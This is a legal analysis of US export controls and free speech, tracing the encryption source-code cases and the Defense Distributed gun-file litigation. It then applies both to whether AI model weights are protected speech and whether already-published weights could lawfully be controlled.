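Under section 742.15(b), publicly available 5D002 source code is not subject to the EAR, even if the developer charges a royalty on commercial products made with it. The one remaining condition is that a developer who publishes source code for "non-standard cryptography" must email the code's internet address or a copy of the code to BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator. Non-standard cryptography broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted.

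After that, a developer who gave only an internet address must send another email if the address changes, but not each time the code there changes. A developer who sent a copy of the code must send a new one whenever the encryption functions change. BIS's guidance page *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* still describes the email as a general requirement, but the regulation limits it to non-standard encryption methods.

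Suppose a developer publicly posts the source code of a messaging app that uses a widely adopted encryption standard. Neither the source code nor a free compiled version of the app is subject to the EAR, and the developer does not have to notify the government. If the developer had invented a proprietary encryption method instead, the code would stay subject to the EAR until the developer emailed the government the required notice.

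If a free app with secret source code meets the criteria for mass-market products, its developer can classify it under a less strict entry, 5D992, and file a report. The exception in § 734.7(b) covers only software classified under 5D002, so the app counts as published once it is free to download. The exception also doesn't cover anything other than software, so a published paper about an encryption method is outside the EAR.

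The notification rule avoids most of what the *Bernstein* majority disliked about licensing. Officials receive an email and have nothing to approve, so they cannot delay or refuse publication. They learn where the code is, which may be useful to an intelligence agency, but gain no power to stop it from spreading.

Bernstein may have contributed to this change, since Commerce loosened the rules less than four months after the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case. But the risk of losing in court was not Commerce's only reason, because the new rule also relaxed controls on mass-market commercial products, which Bernstein's lawsuit was not about.

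The history also shows that publication alone gives little protection from export control. In 1996 Commerce kept downloadable encryption software under control by writing an exception to its own exclusion for published software, and it did the same for certain gun files in 2020. A similar exception for model weights would therefore have precedent, though a court might or might not uphold it. The licence requirement for open source encryption lasted only about three years, but the exception is still in § 734.7(b), and Commerce could tighten its conditions by amending § 742.15(b).

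## What happened when the government tried to control gun files already online?

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes making guns at home, had already posted its files when the State Department objected in 2013, whereas Bernstein and Junger went to court over code they wanted to post. The organisation took its files down, but copies stayed on other websites. The resulting lawsuits began in 2015 and continue today. No appeals court has decided whether the government may require an export licence before somebody posts such files.

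### The Liberator files

The Liberator is a single-shot plastic pistol that people can make with a 3D printer. Its designer, Cody Wilson, founded Defense Distributed. Josh Blackman (2020), one of the organisation's lawyers, recounts in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* that Wilson posted the design files on 5 May 2013 and that the State Department wrote to him three days later.

Officials warned Defense Distributed that it might have released technical data without the approval the ITAR required, and told it to remove the files from public access. They considered posting a file that foreigners could download to be an export. Defense Distributed complied at once, but by then more than 100,000 people had downloaded the design. Three years later, all the files were still on third-party sites such as The Pirate Bay, as Judge W. Eugene Davis (2016) noted in *Defense Distributed v. United States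 Department of State*.

Defense Distributed then asked the State Department which files the ITAR covered. The regulations set a 45-day deadline for such rulings, but the answer took nearly two years. According to the national-security law site Lawfare, officials decided that the ITAR covered six of the original files and several new ones. The new files included instructions for the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that Defense Distributed sold for cutting metal gun parts. Officials did not restrict exports of the machine or its manual.

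### The Texas case

In May 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department in Texas. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop officials from enforcing the approval requirement during the case. To get it, they had to show that they would probably win, that they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that this harm outweighed any harm to the government, and that the order would not damage the public interest.

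Judge Robert Pitman refused to grant a preliminary injunction in August 2015. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, he treated the files as speech but found the ITAR "content-neutral", meaning they were aimed at the security effects of spreading technical data abroad and not at any message. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the rules passed. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured the government.

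The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal to grant an injunction by two votes to one in September 2016. Judge Davis wrote for the majority and relied only on the balance of harms and the public interest. He reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deny Defense Distributed its right to publish for a few years, while wrongly granting it would let Defense Distributed post new files that would "remain online essentially forever", even if the government later won.

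Defense Distributed called this absurd because anyone could already get the files from The Pirate Bay. Davis replied that the injunction would also let the group post files nobody had seen yet, so most of the possible harm had not yet happened. He added that the world might be full of small arms, but it was "not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms".

That is a good reason to keep new files offline while a case continues, but it does not explain what the government gained by keeping the Liberator files off one website when others carried them. The majority never considered the old files separately, perhaps because the plaintiffs had asked for an order covering old and new files.

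The majority also did not decide whether the files were speech, whether posting them was an export, or whether the ITAR imposed an unlawful prior restraint. The government therefore won without an appellate ruling that it had the power it claimed. The full court declined to rehear the case in March 2017, by nine votes to five according to Blackman, and the Supreme Court also declined to hear it.

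### Jones's dissent

Judge Edith Jones dissented from Davis's opinion and would have decided those questions in Defense Distributed's favour. She wrote that in nearly forty years of munitions controls, the State Department had never before tried to enforce them against someone for posting files online.

Jones began with the Arms Export Control Act, which lets the President control exports of defense articles but does not define "export". She concluded from dictionaries and earlier cases that exporting means moving goods to another country for trade, so posting a free file on an American website is not exporting. Her emphasis on trade goes too far. By that definition, a person who emails missile drawings to a foreign army for free would not be exporting them, yet Jones accepted that the government could prosecute people for illegally sending military technology to foreign recipients. Her distinction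 between sending a file to a particular recipient and publishing it for everyone is more convincing.

Jones thought that strict scrutiny applied under the First Amendment because the rules singled out a subject. The State Department was restricting design files for weapons, but not for jewellery or kitchen equipment. The Ninth Circuit had held in *United States v. Mak* (2012) that the ITAR were content-neutral because they define technical data by its function. Jones answered that under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision about signs, some rules that define speech by its function are content-based. The Supreme Court read *Reed* more narrowly in a 2022 case about billboards, so her argument is now weaker.

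The government also argued that the files were functional because they let people make a gun "at the push of a button". Jones disputed this. A computer-aided design (CAD) file describes the shape of an object, and the user needs other software to turn that shape into printer movements, then must assemble the parts and treat some of them with acetone. She concluded that the files differed from blueprints only in degree.

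Jones found the same kind of defects in the ITAR's licensing system that the *Bernstein* majority had found in the encryption rules. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought refusal "advisable", they had taken two years to make a decision that was supposed to take 45 days, and Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items they put on the Munitions List.

She gave more weight than the majority did to the copies already in circulation. She thought publication could hardly be an immediate danger to national security when the same files were widely available and other people had since posted designs for printable handguns that fired six or eight shots. Her argument is persuasive for the Liberator, but not very persuasive for the unpublished Ghost Gunner files, which were the majority's main concern.

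### The settlement and the states

After the case returned to Texas, the trial court encouraged the two sides to settle. The State Department, now under the Trump administration, agreed to let Americans post technical data about many firearms. On 27 July 2018 it issued a "temporary modification" of the Munitions List and a letter to Wilson, Defense Distributed and the foundation.

Washington and other states immediately sued to block both measures. In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018), Judge Robert Lasnik of the Western District of Washington suspended them on 31 July and continued the suspension on 27 August. Blackman writes that people downloaded the files thousands more times before the first order.

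Lasnik vacated the measures in November 2019 on the basis of administrative law, not the First Amendment (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *Litigation Highlight*, 2019). Officials had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice before removing items from the list, and they had not adequately explained why files they had called dangerous in 2015 were acceptable in 2018. The ruling restored the ITAR restriction but did not remove any files from the sites that carried copies.

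### The transfer to Commerce

In January 2020 the State and Commerce departments tried again with full regulations, a pair of companion rules that moved many non-military firearms, and the technical data for making them, from the ITAR to the EAR. The EAR ordinarily excludes published information, so a gun file would have escaped control as soon as someone posted it on a public website. Commerce therefore added an exception to that exclusion, § 734.7(c).

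The states sued again. On 6 March 2020, in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, Judge Richard Jones (2020) issued an injunction that stopped the State Department from transferring to Commerce its control of data and software for making guns or gun parts with 3D printers and similar machines. He let the rest of the transfer go ahead. The injunction stayed in effect until 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021). So for over a year, Commerce controlled exports of many guns while State still controlled the files for printing them.

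### What § 734.7(c) covers

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the exception applies to a file only if it meets several conditions. Such a file "remains subject to the EAR". This does not itself impose a licence requirement, and the exporter must still classify the file and check the destination. But a licence requirement for even one country blocks an ordinary public posting.

The exception covers only "software" or "technology" for producing a firearm or its frame or receiver. The frame or receiver holds the other parts together, and in an AR-15 rifle the lower receiver is the only part that federal law treats as a firearm. Defense Distributed's first uploads included files for the Liberator pistol, two receivers, a trigger guard and a magazine. The exception could cover the files for the pistol and the receivers, but not those for the trigger guard or the magazine.

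The firearm, frame or receiver must also fall under one of four entries on the Commerce Control List: 0A501 (the general entry for firearms), 0A506 (semi-automatic rifles), 0A507 (semi-automatic pistols) or 0A509 (certain parts). BIS created the last three in 2024. The exception does not mention 0A508, the entry for semi-automatic shotguns, so a file for printing a complete semi-automatic shotgun seems to count as published once it is online.

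The rule applies only if somebody has posted the file online in an electronic format. Its examples are AMF, which describes an object for a 3D printer, and G-code, which tells a machine how to move its tools. This condition leaves out printed books and, apparently, files that a library hands out on memory sticks. Commerce had made a similar distinction between print and electronic code in the encryption rules, which Judge Patel found untenable.

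Finally, the file must be "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or any other equipment that uses the file to make the frame, receiver or complete gun. Because the rule covers other equipment, Commerce does not have to amend it whenever somebody invents a new kind of machine.

The hardest question is when a file is "ready". Blackman argues that a CAD file is only halfway to being printable, because the user must choose suitable settings and run it through a program that slices the shape into thin layers. On that view, a developer could avoid the rule by posting an ordinary CAD file and leaving the slicing to the user. But the rule names AMF files as an example, and most printers can't use those until they are sliced either. A file can therefore be "ready" even if the user still has a routine step to perform. It is unclear how much more work a file must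 need to fall outside the rule.

Gun-control groups thought the exception was far too narrow. Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* cites the states' argument that moving the files to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" them. That argument overstates the change for a G-code file that makes a complete pistol, but it is more accurate for design files that need more preparation.

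A new firearms rule that took effect on 30 September 2025 left § 734.7(c) unchanged, although the law firm Thompson Hine describes it as rescinding the 2024 rule in full. In August 2026 the Code still contained the same conditions and listed no amendment to the section after April 2024. BIS kept the 2024 entries with simpler descriptions and returned to its earlier policy on firearms licences. Applicants for a licence to post a covered file might therefore get a more favourable answer, but the same files still need a licence.

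### When courts can review a listing decision

In April 2021, a divided Ninth Circuit panel undid the states' second victory by lifting the injunction in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). People no longer needed the State Department's approval to post gun files online, but § 734.7(c) still kept ready-to-print files under Commerce's control. The *Los Angeles Times* headline *U.S. court says 'ghost gun' plans can be posted online* (2021) was therefore true only with respect to the State Department's approval.

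Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for the majority, held that Congress had barred courts from hearing the states' claims. He did not decide whether the files were dangerous or whether they were speech. Congress had barred the claims through two statutes, one for each department.

22 U.S.C. § 2778(h) bars courts from reviewing the State Department's "designation" of items as defense articles. The states were challenging a decision to take items off the list of defense articles, which is not ordinarily a designation. But in a passage that the Second Amendment Foundation quotes, Nelson read the bar to cover both "designations and undesignations". This makes some sense, since officials are deciding whether an item belongs on the list in either case.

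According to Midpage's summary, 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) exempts the Commerce Department's actions under the Export Control Reform Act from several parts of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law under which people challenge federal regulations. The APA lets a court set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence or did not explain a change of position. The exemption bars that claim and also frees BIS from the APA's usual duty to take public comments before issuing a rule.

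Nelson's reasoning would have barred the arbitrary-and-capricious claim that Lasnik accepted in 2019. Nelson's ruling helped Defense Distributed because it protected a decision to loosen controls, but the same bar would also protect a decision to tighten them.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims. Neither statute mentions them, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must make its intention clear if it wants to bar them. Judge Richey took this approach in Karn's case over encryption code, refusing to review the listing decision but ruling on the First Amendment claim. Judge Edith Jones likewise thought courts should read the ITAR's limits on review narrowly, to avoid blocking constitutional claims.

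A challenger can probably also argue that officials exceeded the power Congress gave them, but this argument is difficult to win. Defense Distributed made it in 2015, and Judge Pitman rejected it because the State Department had at least a plausible basis for treating a worldwide posting as an export.

People facing punishment can dispute whether the rule covers what they did. In *Mak*, for example, the defendant had tried to take submarine technology to China, and the court required prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the information was not in the public domain. A person who posted a gun file could dispute whether it was "ready for insertion".

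Suppose BIS decided to control a file that thousands of people abroad already had. The publisher's most natural objection would be that the control was irrational because it could no longer keep the file from anyone. If the APA applied, a court could ask BIS to answer that objection. On Nelson's reading, the publisher would instead have to raise it in a First Amendment claim, arguing that the control restricted speech without reducing any harm. That claim would depend heavily on whether the file was speech.

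### The New Jersey case

A court came closer to answering that question in a dispute over state law. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files for use by the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey, except registered or licensed gun manufacturers, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The law has no exception for files that are already public.

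Defense Distributed stopped offering downloads before the attorney general's deadline and for a few months mailed the files to customers on memory devices. It resumed online distribution in 2020 but screens visitors, refusing anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

Defense Distributed sued in Texas, and the parties spent years disputing which court should hear the case. It ended up in New Jersey, where a judge dismissed it in 2023. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, unanimously upheld the dismissal.

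Judge Cheryl Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code". Whether it covers a particular use of code depends on the facts, and the person claiming protection must supply them. Krause listed what a court should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
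- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what the code communicates, if anything

This test determines whether the First Amendment applies. If it does, the court must still choose a level of scrutiny and decide whether the law satisfies it.

Krause disagreed with the Sixth Circuit's comparison of source code to a musical score in *Junger*. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can run without expressing anything. She thought the *Bernstein* majority had been more careful because it relied on evidence of how cryptographers used source code to communicate. She also compared code to navigational charts, which courts have treated as tools even though they convey information.

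Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked the facts the test required. It grouped together many kinds of file, including text files about gun laws that the New Jersey statute plainly did not cover. It asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain what the files communicated or how people used them. The trial judge had offered Defense Distributed a chance to add these details, but it declined. Krause therefore did not decide whether CAD files for guns are speech.

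Krause's test is sensible for code that nobody reads, but it is hard for a publisher to apply in advance. The same design file might communicate ideas to an engineer studying the mechanism but serve only as a tool for someone who sends it straight to a 3D printer. A publicly posted file has both kinds of user, and she did not explain which should count.

The full Third Circuit declined to rehear the case in April 2026, and in August Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take it. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. They have a point, since the Sixth Circuit in *Junger* considered a program's function only when weighing the government's reasons, while Krause considers it before deciding whether the First Amendment applies. But they describe the code in their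 case as "communicative", and Krause found that Defense Distributed had not shown that it was.

Blackman and Flores add that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the new test in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu* two weeks after the ruling, and refused a temporary order because the complaint contained too few facts. According to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition, but the justices asked for a response and the state filed one on 25 November. In early December the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

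### How far gun files resemble weights

Gun files and model weights are both functional, but neither does anything alone. A gun file needs software, a printer, plastic and someone to assemble the parts, and weights need a program to run them. However, a trained person can open a CAD file, see the shape of the part and change its dimensions, while nobody can read a weights file that way.

Gun files and model weights are both easy to copy. The Liberator spread within days, much as LLaMA's weights did after the 2023 leak. Because of the government's action, Defense Distributed took down its files, waited years for permission and now turns away foreign visitors, but foreigners could still get the Liberator elsewhere. An order to a developer that had already released its weights would probably achieve as little, except perhaps for the largest models, which fewer sites and users could keep in circulation.

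Davis's argument about permanent harm applies at least as well to unreleased weights as to gun files. It does little to help the government once weights are public, because the harm has already happened.

Gun files differ from model weights mainly in what they can be used to make. A Liberator file produces one kind of object, a pistol, and pistols are on a control list. Officials can check whether a file falls under § 734.7(c) by looking at the object it describes and, if necessary, printing it. A general-purpose model can write a cover letter, translate a contract or help somebody attack a computer network, depending on what the user asks. Its weights are not "for the production of" any particular listed item, so a rule for weights based on § 734.7(c) would have to define the controlled files differently.

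That difference could also matter in court. Krause rejected the argument that New Jersey's statute was too vague, partly because the statute covered a narrow category of digital models that could program a printer to make a gun. A ban on weights that "may be used" to cause harm would cover almost every capable model and give developers much less warning of what was illegal. If a contractor fine-tuned a model to help repair one listed missile, the model's weights would be more like a gun file, because officials could at least name the item the model was meant for.

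## Are model weights protected speech?

The law has not settled whether model weights are protected speech. The Sixth Circuit extended First Amendment protection to source code in *Junger*, and the Third Circuit excluded purely functional code from that protection in 2026, but neither case involved anything like a weights file. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech at all.

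Whether posting a weights file is speech is a separate question from whether a chatbot's answers are speech, though writers on both sides often treat them as one. A ban on chatbots that criticise the president would restrict answers, while a licence requirement for uploading weights restricts distribution of the file, whatever the model is later asked. A judge could protect every answer and still decide that uploading the file, like selling a printing press, is not speech.

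### The case against protection

Rozenshtein thinks code is speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one, and he puts weights "comfortably on the non-speech side of the line". Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, he argues, but people download weights to run them. He prints a set of weights beside a few lines of Python that build a toy model. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't follow the weights.

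He describes weights as instructions to a machine. That is not quite right, but the argument doesn't depend on that description. A clock gear is not an instruction either, and nobody thinks selling one is speech.

In June 2024 Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, extended the argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They observed that no human writes the weights, since training produces them. They also argued that a rule against dangerous models targets what the file does. Their example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or to take precautions against misuse. A developer cannot take most of those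 precautions after posting its weights, so the bill would have stopped some open releases.

The three professors compared restricting a model's release to a burn ban. A county that forbids outdoor fires in a dry year also stops protesters from burning effigies, but its purpose is to prevent wildfires, not to suppress the protest. Similarly, a state that stops the release of a model because it can design a pathogen is not objecting to anything the developer wants to say. This is the argument's strongest point because it holds even if a judge decides that weights are partly expressive.

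*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct. It also notes that security researchers describe weights as valuable operational assets that thieves may target. This adds little support for treating sharing as conduct, because an unpublished novel can also be worth stealing and is still speech.

The Lawfare professors' argument is weaker where it relies on a Supreme Court test for expressive conduct, which requires the actor to intend a particular message that viewers would probably understand. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St. Patrick's Day parade, the Court said that protection does not depend on a narrow, clear message, and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings as an example of protected expression. A better distinction is that Pollock made his paintings for people to look at, while developers make weights for computers to run.

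### The case for protection

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the most direct argument that weights are speech. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, limits the argument to language models, under which a protein-folding model would get only the protection that scientific data gets.

Training text is speech, and Paradis compares the developers who choose it and decide how much each part counts to newspaper editors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority said that a social media company engages in expression when it curates other people's posts, even if algorithms do the sorting. Paradis sees no reason why curation should lose its protection when the result is a set of numbers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC, so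 the weights carry a point of view. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must survive strict scrutiny.

The comparison with editing would be a strong argument against a law that told developers which views to train on, but a much weaker one against an export rule that covers every very capable model regardless of its training text.

Even if model weights are speech, courts wouldn't necessarily apply strict scrutiny to limits on them. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that music is protected but applied a more lenient test to New York's control of the sound system at a Central Park bandshell, because the city wanted to control the volume, not the choice of songs. A rule that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computation looks more like a volume limit than a ban on a kind of music.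 A challenger would answer that officials use computation as a stand-in for what a model can say.

Paradis also separates weights from the algorithms that use them. Algorithms are instructions, so rules on distributing them usually get intermediate scrutiny, while weights are data that represent speech. In practice, this would oddly give a short program that people can read less protection than a huge file that they can't.

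Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which its publisher offers as a starting point for further work, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Paradis. Mark expects courts to protect training and inference algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and teach them. Mark considers weights closer to object code, since nobody debates a model parameter by parameter. Mark's division fits the encryption cases better than Paradis's, because the judges in those cases cared about how people used the code.

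Civil-society groups have focused more on the freedom to publish research and tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told the government that it might need to tailor its policies on open models to the First Amendment. A joint comment led by CDT and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue" (quoted in Rozenshtein). The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits government control over using open models as well as publishing them. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that requested comments, recorded the argument in its report and noted the comparison with open-source software.

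The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) represented Bernstein in the 1990s and still holds this position. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, EFF argued that free expression requires access to software tools, and that limits on AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption. It accepted that serious cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules if they were rational and even-handed.

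The comparison with Bernstein is loose for the hosted service EFF was writing about, because Anthropic's customers wanted to use a product, while Bernstein wanted to publish his own work. An open-weight developer also wants to publish, so the comparison is closer, but the developer still has to show that people learn something from the file itself.

### What users can claim

Users may have rights of their own, even if the developer's upload is not speech. In *AI + 1A* (2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold argues that the First Amendment protects a model's answers because people have a right to receive information from any source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold also treats a company's choices about training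 data and guardrails as editorial decisions, much as Paradis does.

A federal judge in Florida was more doubtful in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. She refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds because she was not convinced that a human had made an expressive choice behind the chatbot's words. The parties later settled. Barthold replies that a human choice anywhere in the chain is enough, as long as the end product is expressive.

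Salib rejects Barthold's view of AI models' answers, arguing that a system that can say essentially anything communicates neither its maker's thoughts nor its user's. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. So both would have courts review a law that cut people off from AI models, though Barthold favors much stricter review.

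Rozenshtein concedes that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game because its object code is not speech. But he argues that most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. How much the users' rights argument helps someone who wants to post weights therefore depends on whether people need the file.

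Hosted models are enough for most people, but a clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside company may need a local copy, as may a researcher who wants to alter the model. Barthold's discussion of *Smith v. California* (1959) supports their argument. The Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for an obscene book without asking whether he knew what was in it, because cautious booksellers would then stock fewer lawful books and the public would lose access to them. A court would still consider the availability of hosted models when deciding how heavily the rule burdened users.

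Export controls complicate the claim further because they target recipients abroad. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no First Amendment rights. The users with a claim are therefore mainly Americans who lose access to a download because the developer cannot keep foreigners out. If the developer can screen visitors, as Defense Distributed does, American users lose much less. The developer could still assert its own right to reach a foreign audience, which the *Bernstein* majority recognised in an opinion that was later withdrawn.

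### Unreadable files, research papers and interpretability

Paradis makes a good argument that a file can be speech even if people cannot read it. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc, yet the government could not ban a recording for that reason. Software turns the pits back into music, just as it turns almost everything people send electronically back into a form they can understand.

Model weights differ from a music disc in what they output. A disc plays every listener the same recording that the musicians made, whereas a weights file can produce a cover letter for one user and a chemistry lesson for another, neither of them written by the developer. Paradis admits that language models abstract their data far more than a disc does, but doubts that this matters under existing doctrine. It probably does matter under the Third Circuit's test, which requires a court to consider what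 the code communicates and to whom. Unreadability alone should therefore not defeat protection, but the developer still needs some other evidence that the weights communicate something.

A paper published alongside the weights does not supply that evidence by itself. The paper is protected, and Rozenshtein says the same of the research and readable source code behind a model. But if a paper also protected the weights, any developer could protect any model by writing a few pages about it.

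The researcher's better argument is that other scientists cannot check the paper's results without the weights file. The *Bernstein* majority gave weight to a similar point, that cryptographers compile one another's code to test it. Rozenshtein considers a related argument, that weights are scientific data like the raw output of a DNA sequencer, and answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. That answer is fair for a popular chatbot but much less so for a model that a university group trained to test a theory, since most people who download it may be checking the work.

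Interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a trained network do, also challenges the case against protection. The Lawfare article noted in 2024 that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. The tools have improved since, so a legal rule that depended on nobody being able to understand weights would become harder to defend each year.

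People can find meaning in model weights even if no one put it there as a message, just as a geologist can learn a great deal from a rock. In deciding whether weights are speech, it matters more whether one person gives them to another in order to explain something.

People do sometimes publish model weights for others to study. Suppose a researcher trains a tiny network to add numbers, works out which weights carry the digits, and posts the file so that others can trace her steps. Her readers use the weights much as cryptographers used Snuffle, and she has a strong claim to protection. A company that posts a frontier model for millions of people to run has a weaker claim, even if a few dozen interpretability researchers also download it. A court could exempt the researcher without striking down the whole rule, and a rule limited to very large models would not apply to her.

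### What the government would have to prove

If posting weights is not speech, courts would apply only the rational-basis test, which requires the government to prove almost nothing. Some limits would remain. The Lawfare professors agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Officials also cannot use a rule on weights to punish a developer for its opinions. EFF accuses the Pentagon of punishing Anthropic for its opinions with sanctions that followed the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A court temporarily blocked those sanctions. EFF left open whether the June export controls were also retaliation or a misguided security measure.

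Rozenshtein also considers a developer who posts weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government would win if it met intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court applied to draft-card burning in United States v. O'Brien.

Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing mass-casualty attacks easily qualifies as a substantial interest. Officials would also need evidence that the model gives attackers real help and that a licence requirement would reduce the danger, but they would not have to choose the least restrictive rule.

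The Lawfare professors give two examples of rules that might still fail: a rule under which officials reject every safety certification without reading it, and a rule with standards deliberately set too high for anyone to meet. A demanding test is different, even if a developer fails it. If experts can get a model to design a new biological weapon and the developer cannot prevent it, the professors think the state may keep the model off the market until safety methods improve.

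Strict scrutiny applies if the rule is based on content. Officials often test a model by reading what it writes, and Mark thinks a court could well treat a mandatory safety test as a restriction on content for that reason. The table shows the legal test a court would probably apply to each of four rules that require a licence before a developer posts the weights of certain models.

| Models covered by the rule | If posting weights is not speech | If posting weights is speech |
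|---|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Rational basis | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Able to break into computer networks | Rational basis | Probably intermediate scrutiny |
| Able to explain how to make a biological weapon | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny if users' rights are at stake | Disputed, possibly strict scrutiny |
| Likely to criticise the government | Almost certainly unconstitutional | Almost certainly unconstitutional |

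To satisfy strict scrutiny, the government would need evidence about the particular kind of model it wants to control. It would also have to explain why milder measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or releasing the model in stages, would not work. Uneven treatment would hurt its case, because a judge could take it as a sign that the rule was not about the danger. EFF complained that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models but not others with similar hacking abilities.

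The government can win even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a test more demanding than intermediate scrutiny and still upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, including in peaceful skills such as using international law. Mark compares this training to open release, which could save dangerous groups time and money. The comparison has a serious weakness because a developer who posts a file for everyone is not coordinating with anyone. The Court was considering help coordinated with a terrorist group, and it stressed that independent advocacy remained legal. The Lawfare professors' suggestion that dangerous capabilities fall into unprotected categories, such as speech integral to a crime, has much the same problem.

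Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to export controls on a large general-purpose model that nobody has yet released. A cautious judge can assume that the First Amendment applies, as Judge Richey did with Karn's diskette, and uphold a well-supported rule without deciding whether weights are speech. However, Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

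### A licensing scheme for either answer

If weights are speech, a licence requirement is also a prior restraint. Vagle proposes that any scheme that licenses weights include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech, so that officials don't have to settle that question first. Mark similarly advises policymakers to assume a high level of protection so that litigation does not undo their work later.

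The *Freedman* safeguards, with their firm deadlines and prompt court review, are a fair guide to what this would involve. The rule would also specify which capabilities justify a refusal and how officials measure them, instead of referring generally to national security.

A developer who receives an is-informed letter has no guarantee of a prompt hearing. Because the Export Control Reform Act limits judicial review, Congress would probably have to change the statute to provide one.

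The Constitution might not require all of these protections. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme for events in a park needed adequate standards and effective court review, but not all of *Freedman*'s procedures. A licence rule based only on training computation might qualify for the same treatment, but one based on the content of a model's outputs might not.

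The main drawback is that testing a new model for dangerous abilities can take longer than a court would tolerate for the review of a film or a pamphlet, and a mistaken release is permanent. A short deadline would push officials either to approve models they had not finished testing or to refuse them on weak evidence, which a judge might then reject. Congress could reduce the problem by having developers submit models well before the planned release, so that most of the testing was done when the official review period began.

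Including safeguards in export controls on model weights is probably worthwhile, even though it limits the government's discretion. If a court later holds that weights are not speech, the government will still have a clearer rule. If the court holds that they are speech, it could immediately strike down a scheme without safeguards, perhaps while a developer is waiting to upload a dangerous model.

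## Could the United States lawfully control weights that are already public?

Commerce could write a rule against sending certain public weights abroad, and the rule would have a fair chance in court if it covered only very capable models. Its two weak points would be a clause in the export statute that protects "informational materials" and the difficulty of showing that the rule still prevented anything.

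### Drafting a third exception

BIS has already made two exceptions to the exclusion for published information, one for encryption software and one for gun files. A third would become paragraph (d) of § 734.7. The Code of Federal Regulations opens that section with "Except as set forth in paragraphs (b) and (c)", so BIS would have to amend those words as well. The new paragraph might read:

> Technology consisting of the parameters of an AI model controlled under [a new ECCN] remains subject to the EAR when posted on the internet, regardless of who posted it or when.

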